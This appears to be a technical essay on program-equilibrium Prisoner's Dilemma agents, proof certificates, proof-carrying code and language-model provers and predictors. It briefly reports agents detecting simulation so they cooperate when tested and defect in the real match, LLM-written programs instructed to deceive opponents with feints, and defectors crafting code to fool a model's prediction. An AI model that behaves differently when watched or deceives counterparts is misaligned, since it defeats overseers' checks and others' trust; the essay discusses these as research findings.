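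Participants also discussed how a program might detect that it was being simulated, so that it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real match. One suggestion was to call functions inside one another until the computer reported an error, which would show how deeply the program was already nested. An ε-grounded FairBot has no protection against this unless it can make the simulation look exactly like the real match.

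A tournament in 2014 used a repeated game and let programs simulate their opponents but not read their source code. Its organizer agreed with a critic that this gave the programs much less information, and said the choice was deliberate. The restriction also ruled out programs like CliqueBot. Filan took part in a later tournament on the prediction market site Manifold, where entries were short JavaScript programs and any that timed out were disqualified. Each person could submit up to three programs and bet on the winner. Filan realized afterwards that he should have submitted two programs that cooperated only with his third, and bet on the third.

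The participant who proposed ModalPrime was right that an exhaustive search for proofs would have run out of time in the 2013 tournament. Even a machine that checked 10^18 strings per second could not check every string of 11 symbols in ten seconds.

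## Asking the other side to supply the proof

A ten-second limit rules out an exhaustive search, but ordinary software can check a finished proof of more than 20 million symbols in that time. An agent can therefore ask its opponent for a certificate, which is a proof supplied together with a program, and check that instead of searching for a proof itself.

### What checking costs

A checker goes through a proof line by line. If each line gives the rule it uses, the earlier lines it depends on and the substitution for each variable, the checker doesn't have to search for any of them, and its work is roughly proportional to the proof's length. *Arithmetic in Metamath, Case Study* (2015) describes this for Metamath, a proof language that stores every substitution even though slower software could work them out.

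If a checker needs 100 steps per symbol, checking a proof of 10,000 symbols takes a million steps, or about a thousandth of a second. If the work grows with the square of the length, as Hutter estimated, checking takes about a tenth of a second. An exhaustive search for the same proof would have to try about 10^18,062 strings.

Actual checkers reach these speeds. *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) checked a library of more than 34,000 proofs in 195 milliseconds, or about 6 microseconds per proof. *bpf*, a 2025 proposal for the Linux kernel, reports checking an 8-megabyte proof within three seconds. At that rate, 10,000 symbols take about four milliseconds. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) tested checkers on proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes. Each showed that a propositional formula has no satisfying assignment, which is the kind of proof an agent needs to show that SatBot defects.

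*Arithmetic in Metamath, Case Study* suggests that a proof recording a computation needs about as many steps as the computation itself. If the opponent's certificate only records its run, checking it would save the receiver little computation compared with running the program.

### Who should find the proof

The online discussion that produced ModalPrime also contains an argument for certificates. An agent that intends to cooperate wants other agents to be able to prove that it will. It can spend a long time finding a proof about itself, because it does this once and can then give the proof to everyone it meets. A receiver that constantly meets new agents doesn't have time for a long search on each of them.

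Suppose 1,000 agents all play one another, and finding a proof takes an hour while checking one takes four milliseconds. If every agent searches for a proof about every opponent, the 999,000 searches take 114 years of computing time. If each agent instead finds one proof about itself for its opponents to check, the searches take 1,000 hours and the checks add little more than an hour.

The programmer is in an even better position than the agent to supply the proof, because programmers usually know why their programs work. Another participant in the discussion remarked that a search is necessary only for unknown code. But someone who arrived at a program by trial and error may have no argument to write down.

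An opponent's incentive to supply a proof depends on how the receiver will use it. FairBot_k cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so a cooperative opponent gains by supplying one. CUPOD defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, which a defector would not supply.

### Proof-carrying code

Operating systems face a similar problem when they run code from a stranger. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the stranger should attach a proof that the code is safe. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the theory behind the method. It has five steps:

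1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. This states which operations the code may perform under which conditions, what the receiver guarantees when it starts the code, and which rules a proof may use.
2. The producer runs a condition generator on the code. This program goes through the instructions and writes a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof with the code.
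4. The receiver runs the same generator on the code it received, and checks that the attached proof proves the resulting formula.
5. If the check succeeds, the receiver runs the code as often as it likes without further checks.

In one of Necula and Lee's examples, an operating system lets a user's program access one entry in a table. The entry consists of a tag and a number, and the program may change the number only if the tag is not zero. Their seven-instruction program adds one to the number when this is allowed. The generated formula states that the program may read both parts of the entry and may write the number if the tag is not zero. The receiver checks the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

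The receiver doesn't need to trust the producer or the software that found the proof. If someone changes the code in transit, the formula normally changes too, and the proof no longer fits it. If the proof still fits, the altered code is also safe. The receiver must still trust its policy, the condition generator and the checker, which took about five pages of C code.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives, and on a routine that computes a checksum.

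| Program | Instructions | Code and proof together | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| Accept IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| Accept packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| Accept TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |
| Compute a checksum, using a loop | 39 | 1,610 bytes | 3.6 ms |

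Finding the proofs for the filters took five to ten seconds when the theorem prover needed no help, at least two thousand times as long as checking them. The receiver also quickly recovers the time spent checking. Compared with a standard filter that checks every memory access as it runs, the last of the four filters saved enough time to make up for its proof check after 1,200 packets, or about one second of traffic on the measured network.

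These programs are tiny, but Necula and Lee still had to write the loop's invariant by hand. An invariant is a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats, and a proof about a loop needs one. They also warn that a proof can be exponentially longer than the program when the code has many conditional branches in a row, although none of their examples had this problem.

The size of a proof also depends on its notation. Necula's later textbook chapter, *Proof-Carrying Code*, shows that a standard notation needs six copies of a formula F to prove "if F, then F and F", a statement that contains only three. Necula leaves out the repeated copies and has the checker fill them in from the statement it is checking. An agent with limited resources for proofs can therefore prove more in some notations than in others.

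### Writing the program and the proof together

Some programming languages, such as Agda and Idris, let the programmer write the proof as part of the program. A function's type can describe what the function must do, such as return its input list in sorted order. The compiler accepts the function only if the code also proves that it does so. Programmers call the result correct by construction.

A receiver who gets machine code instead of the original program needs a proof about the machine code. Necula proposes a certifying compiler, which translates the proof along with the program. This is fairly easy for properties that the original language already guarantees, because the compiler tracks the type of value each register holds, and those facts make up most of the loop invariants. *VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar arrangement for Linux kernel extensions. The programmer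 annotates the source code, a compiler carries the annotations over to the compiled program, and a small checker verifies the result.

Most of this work concerns safety, such as which parts of memory a program may use. A policy can also set a condition on the program's result, such as requiring it to be C. But Necula's guarantee covers the result only if the program stops, so a program that runs forever meets any such condition. The packet-filter policy allows only forward jumps, which ensures that programs stop. FairBot_k needs a loop to search for proofs, so its author would have to prove separately that the loop ends, which is easy because the search has a budget.

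### A certificate for an opponent not yet known

An operating system publishes its policy before anyone writes code for it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the certificate has to show that the program cooperates with its opponent, and the programmer doesn't yet know who the opponent will be. The certificate therefore has to be a general statement that the opponent can apply to itself.

| Program | What its certificate can state | What a FairBot that receives it still has to prove |
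|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | It cooperates with everyone | Nothing, apart from inserting its own code |
| FairBot | It is G-fair | That both agents cooperate |
| PrudentBot | It cooperates with anyone who provably cooperates with it and provably defects against DefectBot | That both agents cooperate, and that the receiver defects against DefectBot |
| CliqueBot | It cooperates only with its own text | It cannot prove cooperation, because CliqueBot defects |

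G-fairness means cooperating with every opponent whose cooperation is provable within the budget. This property follows from FairBot's code as long as its search doesn't miss any such proof. An invariant for the exhaustive search is that no string tried so far is a valid proof of the opponent's cooperation.

FairBot can also prepare the extra proof for PrudentBot in advance. Its move against DefectBot doesn't depend on PrudentBot, so it can give the same short proof in PA+1 to every PrudentBot it meets.

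The certificate can't quote the whole file that contains it, because it would have to be longer than itself. Necula and Lee's format avoids this by storing the code and the proof in separate sections, with the proof referring only to the code. This separation also keeps a long certificate from adding to the length of the opponent's code, which determines the budget G-fairness requires.

### What two G-fair agents still have to prove

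Suppose A_m and B_n each attach a proof of G-fairness as a certificate. Neither certificate shows that its owner will cooperate in this match, because G-fairness guarantees cooperation only if the opponent's cooperation is provable. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, derives cooperation from the two certificates using his bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let P(k) be the statement that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both above k. The two certificates imply that a short enough proof of P(k) would make P(k) true, so by the theorem, P(k) is provable for every k above some threshold.

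Each agent then inserts the values of m and n to get a proof about this match. If the proof of P(k) has f(k) symbols, this proof has at most 4f(k) + 2 log m + log n symbols, plus a constant. If f(k) is 10,000 and both budget parameters are about a million, the limit is 40,060 symbols plus the constant.

Once a program has both certificates, it can carry out these steps for any pair of G-fair agents without a search. The finished proof is longer than the two certificates together, because Löb's argument includes a proof that an earlier part of the proof is valid. If a proof of validity is ten times as long as the proof it verifies, two certificates of 10,000 symbols each add about 200,000 symbols in total. At the Linux checker's rate, checking those symbols takes less than a tenth of a second.

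An agent that uses this shortcut should still keep the full search in its code:

```
CertifiedFairBot_k(X):   build a proof that X cooperates with me,
                         using X's certificate and my own
                         if the proof is valid and within my budget
                         then return C
                         else search all proofs within my budget, as FairBot does
```

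The last line runs a search that would never finish in practice. It is there because G-fairness requires the agent to cooperate whenever a suitable proof exists, even one that nobody has supplied. If the last line were "return D", the agent would no longer be G-fair, and Critch's argument would fail. With the search, the program makes the same moves as FairBot, and two copies with certificates finish quickly because neither reaches the last line.

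Certificates save the agent from searching for a proof, but they don't make the shortest proof any shorter. If no proof of CupodTrollBot_k's cooperation fits within FairBot_k's budget, CupodTrollBot_k can't supply one that does. A designer could let the agent accept proofs much longer than any it could search for. Suppose the proof that CupodTrollBot_k's search fails takes k² symbols. With k = 10,000, the proof has 100 million symbols and takes about 40 seconds to check. With k = 1,000,000, checking takes more than four days.

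### Agreeing on the system and the property

Both sides must accept the same rules of proof, or at least share enough of them. Necula admits that he and Lee chose their axioms for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as they needed them. He expects that widespread use would require all receivers to adopt the same logic.

Some newer checkers are more flexible. Metamath Zero reads its axioms from a file. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) describes teaching software built on Metamath Zero and reports that adding a new proof system doesn't require changing the trusted checker. This lets an agent check proofs in an unfamiliar system, but it doesn't justify trusting that system's axioms. If an agent accepted any axioms its opponent sent, a defector could include the axiom "I cooperate". Necula and Lee suggest letting the producer propose a new policy, which the receiver accepts only if it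 can establish that the policy implies the receiver's own basic requirements.

The players must also agree on the property to prove. If their versions of G-fairness use different functions G, both players can use the smaller one, as long as it is large enough for Critch's theorem, because a player that considers longer proofs also considers all the shorter ones. A more serious problem is a valid proof of the wrong statement, such as one about fairness toward a single opponent. The receiver should therefore write its own statement of the property, using the code it received, as in proof-carrying code.

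### Opponents that attach nothing

If an opponent attaches no proof, FairBot can search briefly for one and defect if it finds none. This is safe, but FairBot will defect against some programs that would have cooperated, because they came without a proof.

Receivers who reward certificates give programmers a reason to supply them, but only if there are enough such receivers. If a program will meet 1,000 opponents and 5% of them cooperate only when they have a proof, a certificate adds at most 50 points to the program's score. A programmer who would have to give up more than 50 points to produce the proof does better without it.

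An opponent may also attach a false proof, which the checker rejects, or an enormous one, which a length limit keeps from taking too much time. The remaining risk is a file that exploits a bug in the checker. Carneiro treats every proof file as if it came from a malicious stranger on the internet, and runs the checker as a separate process so that faults in other software can't easily affect it.

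### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

A proof about a program is useless if the opponent runs a different one. Critch imagines two FairBots on separate computers in separate rooms, which print their moves at the same time. Once one FairBot has finished its proof, the other cannot gain by printing D, because a program that printed D would be a different program, and the first FairBot would have read different code. This argument holds only if each computer runs the code that its opponent read.

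Necula and Lee's operating system doesn't have this problem, because it runs the same code it checked. Tennenholtz's game avoids it too, as long as the players trust the computer that runs both programs. When each player uses its own machine, a digital signature can show who issued the code, but not what the code does or whether the machine is running it.

The assurance doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose an opponent shows the code of a FairBot and actually runs it with probability q, but otherwise runs DefectBot. An agent that cooperates because of that code gets 2q points on average, while one that always defects gets 1, so cooperating is better if q is above one half. But a player who can switch programs unnoticed gets 3 points instead of 2 by switching, so q will not stay high unless something prevents the switch.

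Even an honest player's machine may not do what the source code specifies, for instance because of a fault in the compiler. Carneiro lists several levels at which one could prove a program correct, from an abstract description of its code, to the machine code, down to the chip's logic gates and manufacture. He aims for machine code, because a proof about a particular chip would apply only to that chip, and most manufacturers keep their designs secret. A stronger guarantee can also make a checker slower. The fastest verified checker in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* relies on an ordinary compiler. It was about eight times faster than a checker whose guarantee extends to its machine code, though the timings came from one busy laptop.

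Duclaux and colleagues describe full access to an opponent's program as a strong assumption, and also study agents with only partial information. Their examples include an AI model that others can question but can't inspect internally. In this version of the game, a program receives a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. If the list is the same whatever the opponent submits, the game is effectively the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players defect. In their experiments, more information led to more cooperation. A certificate alone can't replace missing code, because the receiver needs the code to work out which statement the proof should establish.

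## Finding proofs with automated provers and language models

Someone still has to find the proof that goes into a certificate. Exhaustive search would never reach a proof even 100 symbols long. Logicians find much longer proofs because they try only the steps that look promising. Software can now search in a similar way, with a language model suggesting steps and an ordinary program checking them.

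### How a learned prover works

Much of this work uses Lean, the language in which Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs about agents. Lean is a proof assistant, which means that it keeps track of what a proof still has to establish and checks each step. The model and Lean work in a loop:

1. A person or a model states the theorem in Lean, for example "CooperateBot returns C on every input".
2. The model proposes a step, such as splitting the claim into cases or applying an earlier theorem. It may also write a whole proof at once.
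3. Lean carries out the step and returns either the remaining goals or an error message.
4. The model uses this reply to choose its next step or correct the last one.
5. When no goals remain, Lean's kernel checks the complete proof. The kernel is a small program that applies only the basic rules of the logic.

The method is fast only if the model predicts proof steps accurately. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model predicts each one correctly 90% of the time. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the model needs about eight attempts on average. If it is right only half the time, it needs about a million.

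Long proofs remain difficult even when the prover gets each step right 90% of the time, because a 200-step proof then takes about 1.4 billion attempts. If the prover can split the theorem into ten lemmas of 20 steps each and prove them separately, about 80 attempts are enough, but it first has to find the right lemmas. *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 2* describes a system that works this way on theorems from theoretical computer science. Its six language-model agents split a theorem into lemmas, look for counterexamples, prove each lemma and assemble the results, while an ordinary program with fixed rules coordinates them.

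As with proof-carrying code, a reader has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the definitions, but not the author of the proof. The reader must also check that the theorem says what it should. Levine imagines a tool that returns a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted. Duclaux and colleagues reduced what a reader has to check to ten definitions, including those of a proof's length and a program's move. Their proofs use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

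### What provers could do by 2026

Liu, Zhou and colleagues write in *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) that the dominant approach to formal proof is to use systems that coordinate several models and tools. They propose using a general coding agent as the prover instead of models trained specifically for proofs.

*AutoformBot* (2026), one of the largest of these projects, used thousands of language-model agents to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. The result has more than 45,000 definitions, theorems and other declarations in 500,000 lines. Translating textbooks is easier than finding proofs that nobody has written down, because textbooks usually explain why their theorems are true.

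Proofs about programs are closer to what an agent needs. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on CLEVER, a set of problems that require writing a program in Lean and proving it correct.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write a formal specification of what the program should do | 98.8% arguably valid |
| Certify a program against a correct specification supplied by the benchmark | 87.5% |
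| Complete the whole process from specification to proof | 98.1% of the self-consistent entries |

On the correct part of the benchmark, the benchmark's own scoring accepted only 81.3% of the specifications. This disagreement matters less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the specification is always that the opponent returns C when it reads this agent's code, so the 87.5% figure is more relevant. But a system that writes both the program and the proof can choose a program that is easy to reason about, like a programmer preparing a certificate. An agent that reads a stranger's code has to take the code as it is.

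### A FairBot that uses a learned prover

A designer could replace FairBot's exhaustive search with a learned prover.

```
ProverBot(X):   state the theorem "X(ProverBot) = C"
                let the model work on a proof for ten minutes
                if the kernel accepts the proof
                then return C
                else return D
```

Like FairBot_k, ProverBot is safe from exploitation however bad its search is. It should easily find a proof that CooperateBot cooperates, and it can cooperate with any program if the model can prove in time that the program will cooperate with it.

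Two copies of ProverBot will probably defect against each other. ProverBot lacks the full search in CertifiedFairBot's last line, so nothing in its code guarantees that the model will find every short enough proof, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. To prove that its copy cooperates, each would have to prove that a large neural network succeeds at a particular task.

If the designer adds the full search after the model's attempt, and counts only proofs within the budget k, the argument for two FairBots holds again. But when ProverBot meets a defector, the model finds no proof, and the full search then takes longer than anyone can wait. It may be more practical to use the model before the game to write the certificate that a CertifiedFairBot carries.

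### Matches settled in Lean

The best evidence about proofs in these games comes from the Lean formalization by Duclaux and colleagues. They proved what the agents would do because running the agents' exhaustive searches was impractical.

The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code. The work took about two months and produced about 11,000 theorems and lemmas.

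| Part of the formalization | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| The proof system, the programs and a first version of the bounded Löb theorem | 23,000 |
| The polynomial limit on the cost of checking a proof inside the system | 96,000 |
| Outcomes of matches between twelve programs | 20,000 |
| Programs with partial information about their opponents | 14,000 |
| Reading guide and checks | 6,000 |

The twelve programs form 78 pairs, including each program paired with a copy of itself, so proving the outcomes took about 260 lines per pair. Most of the work went into general results that can be reused in proofs about other programs.

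The formalization settles every pair except the nine that depend on the open question about short proofs of consistency. A better prover could settle those nine only by resolving that question.

Each theorem about an outcome holds either at every budget or, like the one for FairBot_k against CooperateBot, at every sufficiently large budget. Duclaux and colleagues show that "CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot_k" is true for every k in every mathematical structure that satisfies their axioms. By Gödel's completeness theorem, the general statement therefore has a proof, and FairBot_k finds the version for its own k once its budget is large enough. The completeness theorem doesn't give the proof or its length, so a designer can't use the Lean theorem to determine whether a budget of one million symbols is enough, and FairBot_k couldn't use it as a certificate.

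Levine suggests finding such thresholds by running a bounded proof search in a weak formal system for two specific agents and recording the smallest budget at which they cooperate. Levine also asks how long the shortest proof of φ can be when □φ → φ, the starting point of Löb's theorem, has a proof of k symbols. An upper bound polynomial in k, with explicit constants, would let designers calculate a sufficient budget.

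An earlier paper by the same group, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), tested how much of this work a model can do without help. It covers nine programs, which form 45 pairs. People wrote Lean proofs of all 45 outcomes, and an automated pipeline built around a language model then proved 40 of them again. That is a high rate, but the pipeline had a finished library to build on, and people had already shown that each outcome had a manageable proof.

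A. M. Berns's Lean library for unlimited provability, *Formalized Agent Foundations* (2026), includes the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues. The table method already settles any single match between modal agents, so a formalization is more useful for general theorems about them, where a mistake in a long argument is easy to miss.

### Predicting a move without a proof

A language model can also read an opponent's code and predict what it will do without proving it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how often such predictions are right. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from Axelrod, a public Python library, and asked a model whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

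They tested three versions of each program to see whether the models were relying on helpful names and comments. The versions were the original, one with neutral class names and no comments, and one with all the names replaced by random strings.

| Model | Original | Neutral class names | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
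| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The last three models were told to reason step by step, which helped a great deal. These instructions raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original programs from 40.2% to 79.7%. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

The small effect of renaming suggests that the stronger models follow the logic of the code. But even at the best accuracy, 88.0%, a model gets about 29 of the 239 programs wrong. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner obtained the correct answers by running each program for ten rounds, so on this task simulation takes little computation and is more reliable than a language model.

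The models did worse on programs that make random choices. This may be partly because such a program can cooperate for ten rounds in one run and defect in the next, so the answer can change between runs.

The test is also easier than the problem an agent faces in a match, because an opponent that always cooperates doesn't read any code. When two agents each predict the other, the correct prediction about one depends on what the other predicts.

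Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play each other. In each of ten stages, two copies of the model Kimi K2 each described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program. The programs could read each other's source code and played ten rounds. Before the next stage, each copy received the code its opponent had just used. The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect colored coins on a grid. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own color and loses two when the opponent takes a coin of that color.

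Some models had instructions only to maximize their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. Those instructed to deceive when it helped tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they wrote programs with feints, but they did not score much higher than their opponents. Those instructed not to deceive relied heavily on countermeasures. These results come from one model playing itself in ten runs per pairing, so they don't show how a stronger model would do against a weaker one.

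Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use a language model to write a program in response to the opponent's code. They run the new program against the opponent, test it for programming errors, and give the results to the model as text so that it can revise the program. They tested the method on simple coordination games and on a task where players gather food together on a grid. Players in such games have little reason to mislead each other, so the tests provide little evidence of how the method would perform in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

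Lin and colleagues present the language model as an approximate interpreter of code, which reduces the need for formal verification. They object that verification is undecidable in general and that trivial changes to the code can break it. The second objection applies to CliqueBot but not to FairBot.

A player's behavior can also depend on its opponent's internal description without the player reading any code. In *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), each player chooses numerical parameters, and a fixed formula turns both players' parameters into probabilities of cooperating.

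### What happens to the guarantee against exploitation

A proof and a prediction differ most when they support a decision to cooperate. Consider an agent that relies on a prediction alone:

```
GuessBot(X):   ask a language model whether X cooperates with GuessBot
               if the answer is yes
               then return C
               else return D
```

If the model wrongly answers yes, GuessBot cooperates with a defector and gets 0. A valid proof in a sound system rules out this error, but the model's accuracy on other programs doesn't.

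Suppose the model misclassifies 12% of defectors and 12% of cooperators. An opponent that always defects then averages 1.24 points, and GuessBot averages 0.88 against it. An opponent that cooperates averages 1.76. Opponents therefore do better by cooperating, so GuessBot can encourage cooperation without proving anything. With these payoffs, this is true as long as the two error rates add up to less than 50%.

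The ε-grounded FairBot has the same average loss against DefectBot when ε is 0.12. But its designer chooses ε, and the opponent can't change how often the agent cooperates outright, whereas GuessBot's error rate depends on the program it reads. An opponent with access to the same model can try different versions of a defecting program until the model misclassifies one as a cooperator. If the model always gives the same answer for the same code, that program gets 3 points against GuessBot every time. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test with random names measures how hard-to-read code affects models, not how code written to fool a particular model does.

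Two GuessBots can also defect against each other needlessly. If both models predict the same move, whether cooperation or defection, both agents make it. Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate, but GuessBot has no such guarantee, so the outcome depends on what each model predicts. Most of the researchers Critch and colleagues questioned expected two FairBots to defect. If language models also predict defection between agents that predict each other, two GuessBots will defect.

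Levine points out that an agent may want a degree of confidence about an unfamiliar program before it has a proof. One way to assign such confidence is logical induction, which gives each statement a price, as if it were a stock, and adjusts the prices as a slow process proves more theorems. No trader that runs in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profit from these prices. This guarantee is about the long run, so the price of "X cooperates" can still be badly wrong in one match, and an agent that cooperates when that price is high can lose to a defector.

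An agent can safely use a prediction to decide when to stop looking for a proof. If the model predicts defection, the agent can defect at once. If the prediction is wrong, the agent may miss out on mutual cooperation, but nobody can exploit it. Like ProverBot's time limit, though, this shortcut removes the guarantee that the agent cooperates whenever a short proof exists.

### Typical opponents and the worst case

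The success rates so far are for typical cases: textbook theorems, benchmark problems, and short strategies that people wrote for tournaments or research. They don't change the worst-case results. A language model combined with a proof checker is still an algorithm, so if it could find every short proof in polynomial time, P would equal NP. A better prover also can't help when no proof fits within the agent's budget.

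For FairBot, typical cases matter most, because an opponent gains nothing by making its cooperation hard to prove. Suppose a FairBot with a learned prover meets opponents that cooperate if and only if it does. Claude Code failed 12.5% of the time when certifying programs on the CLEVER benchmark. If the prover fails on the same share of opponents, FairBot's average payoff falls from 2 to 1.875. That loss is small, but real opponents could be much harder than the benchmark.

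The same success rate is weak evidence of how well CUPOD or GuessBot would perform, because their opponents benefit when the analysis goes wrong. A defector needs to find only one program that the prover or the model gets wrong, and other defectors can then copy it.
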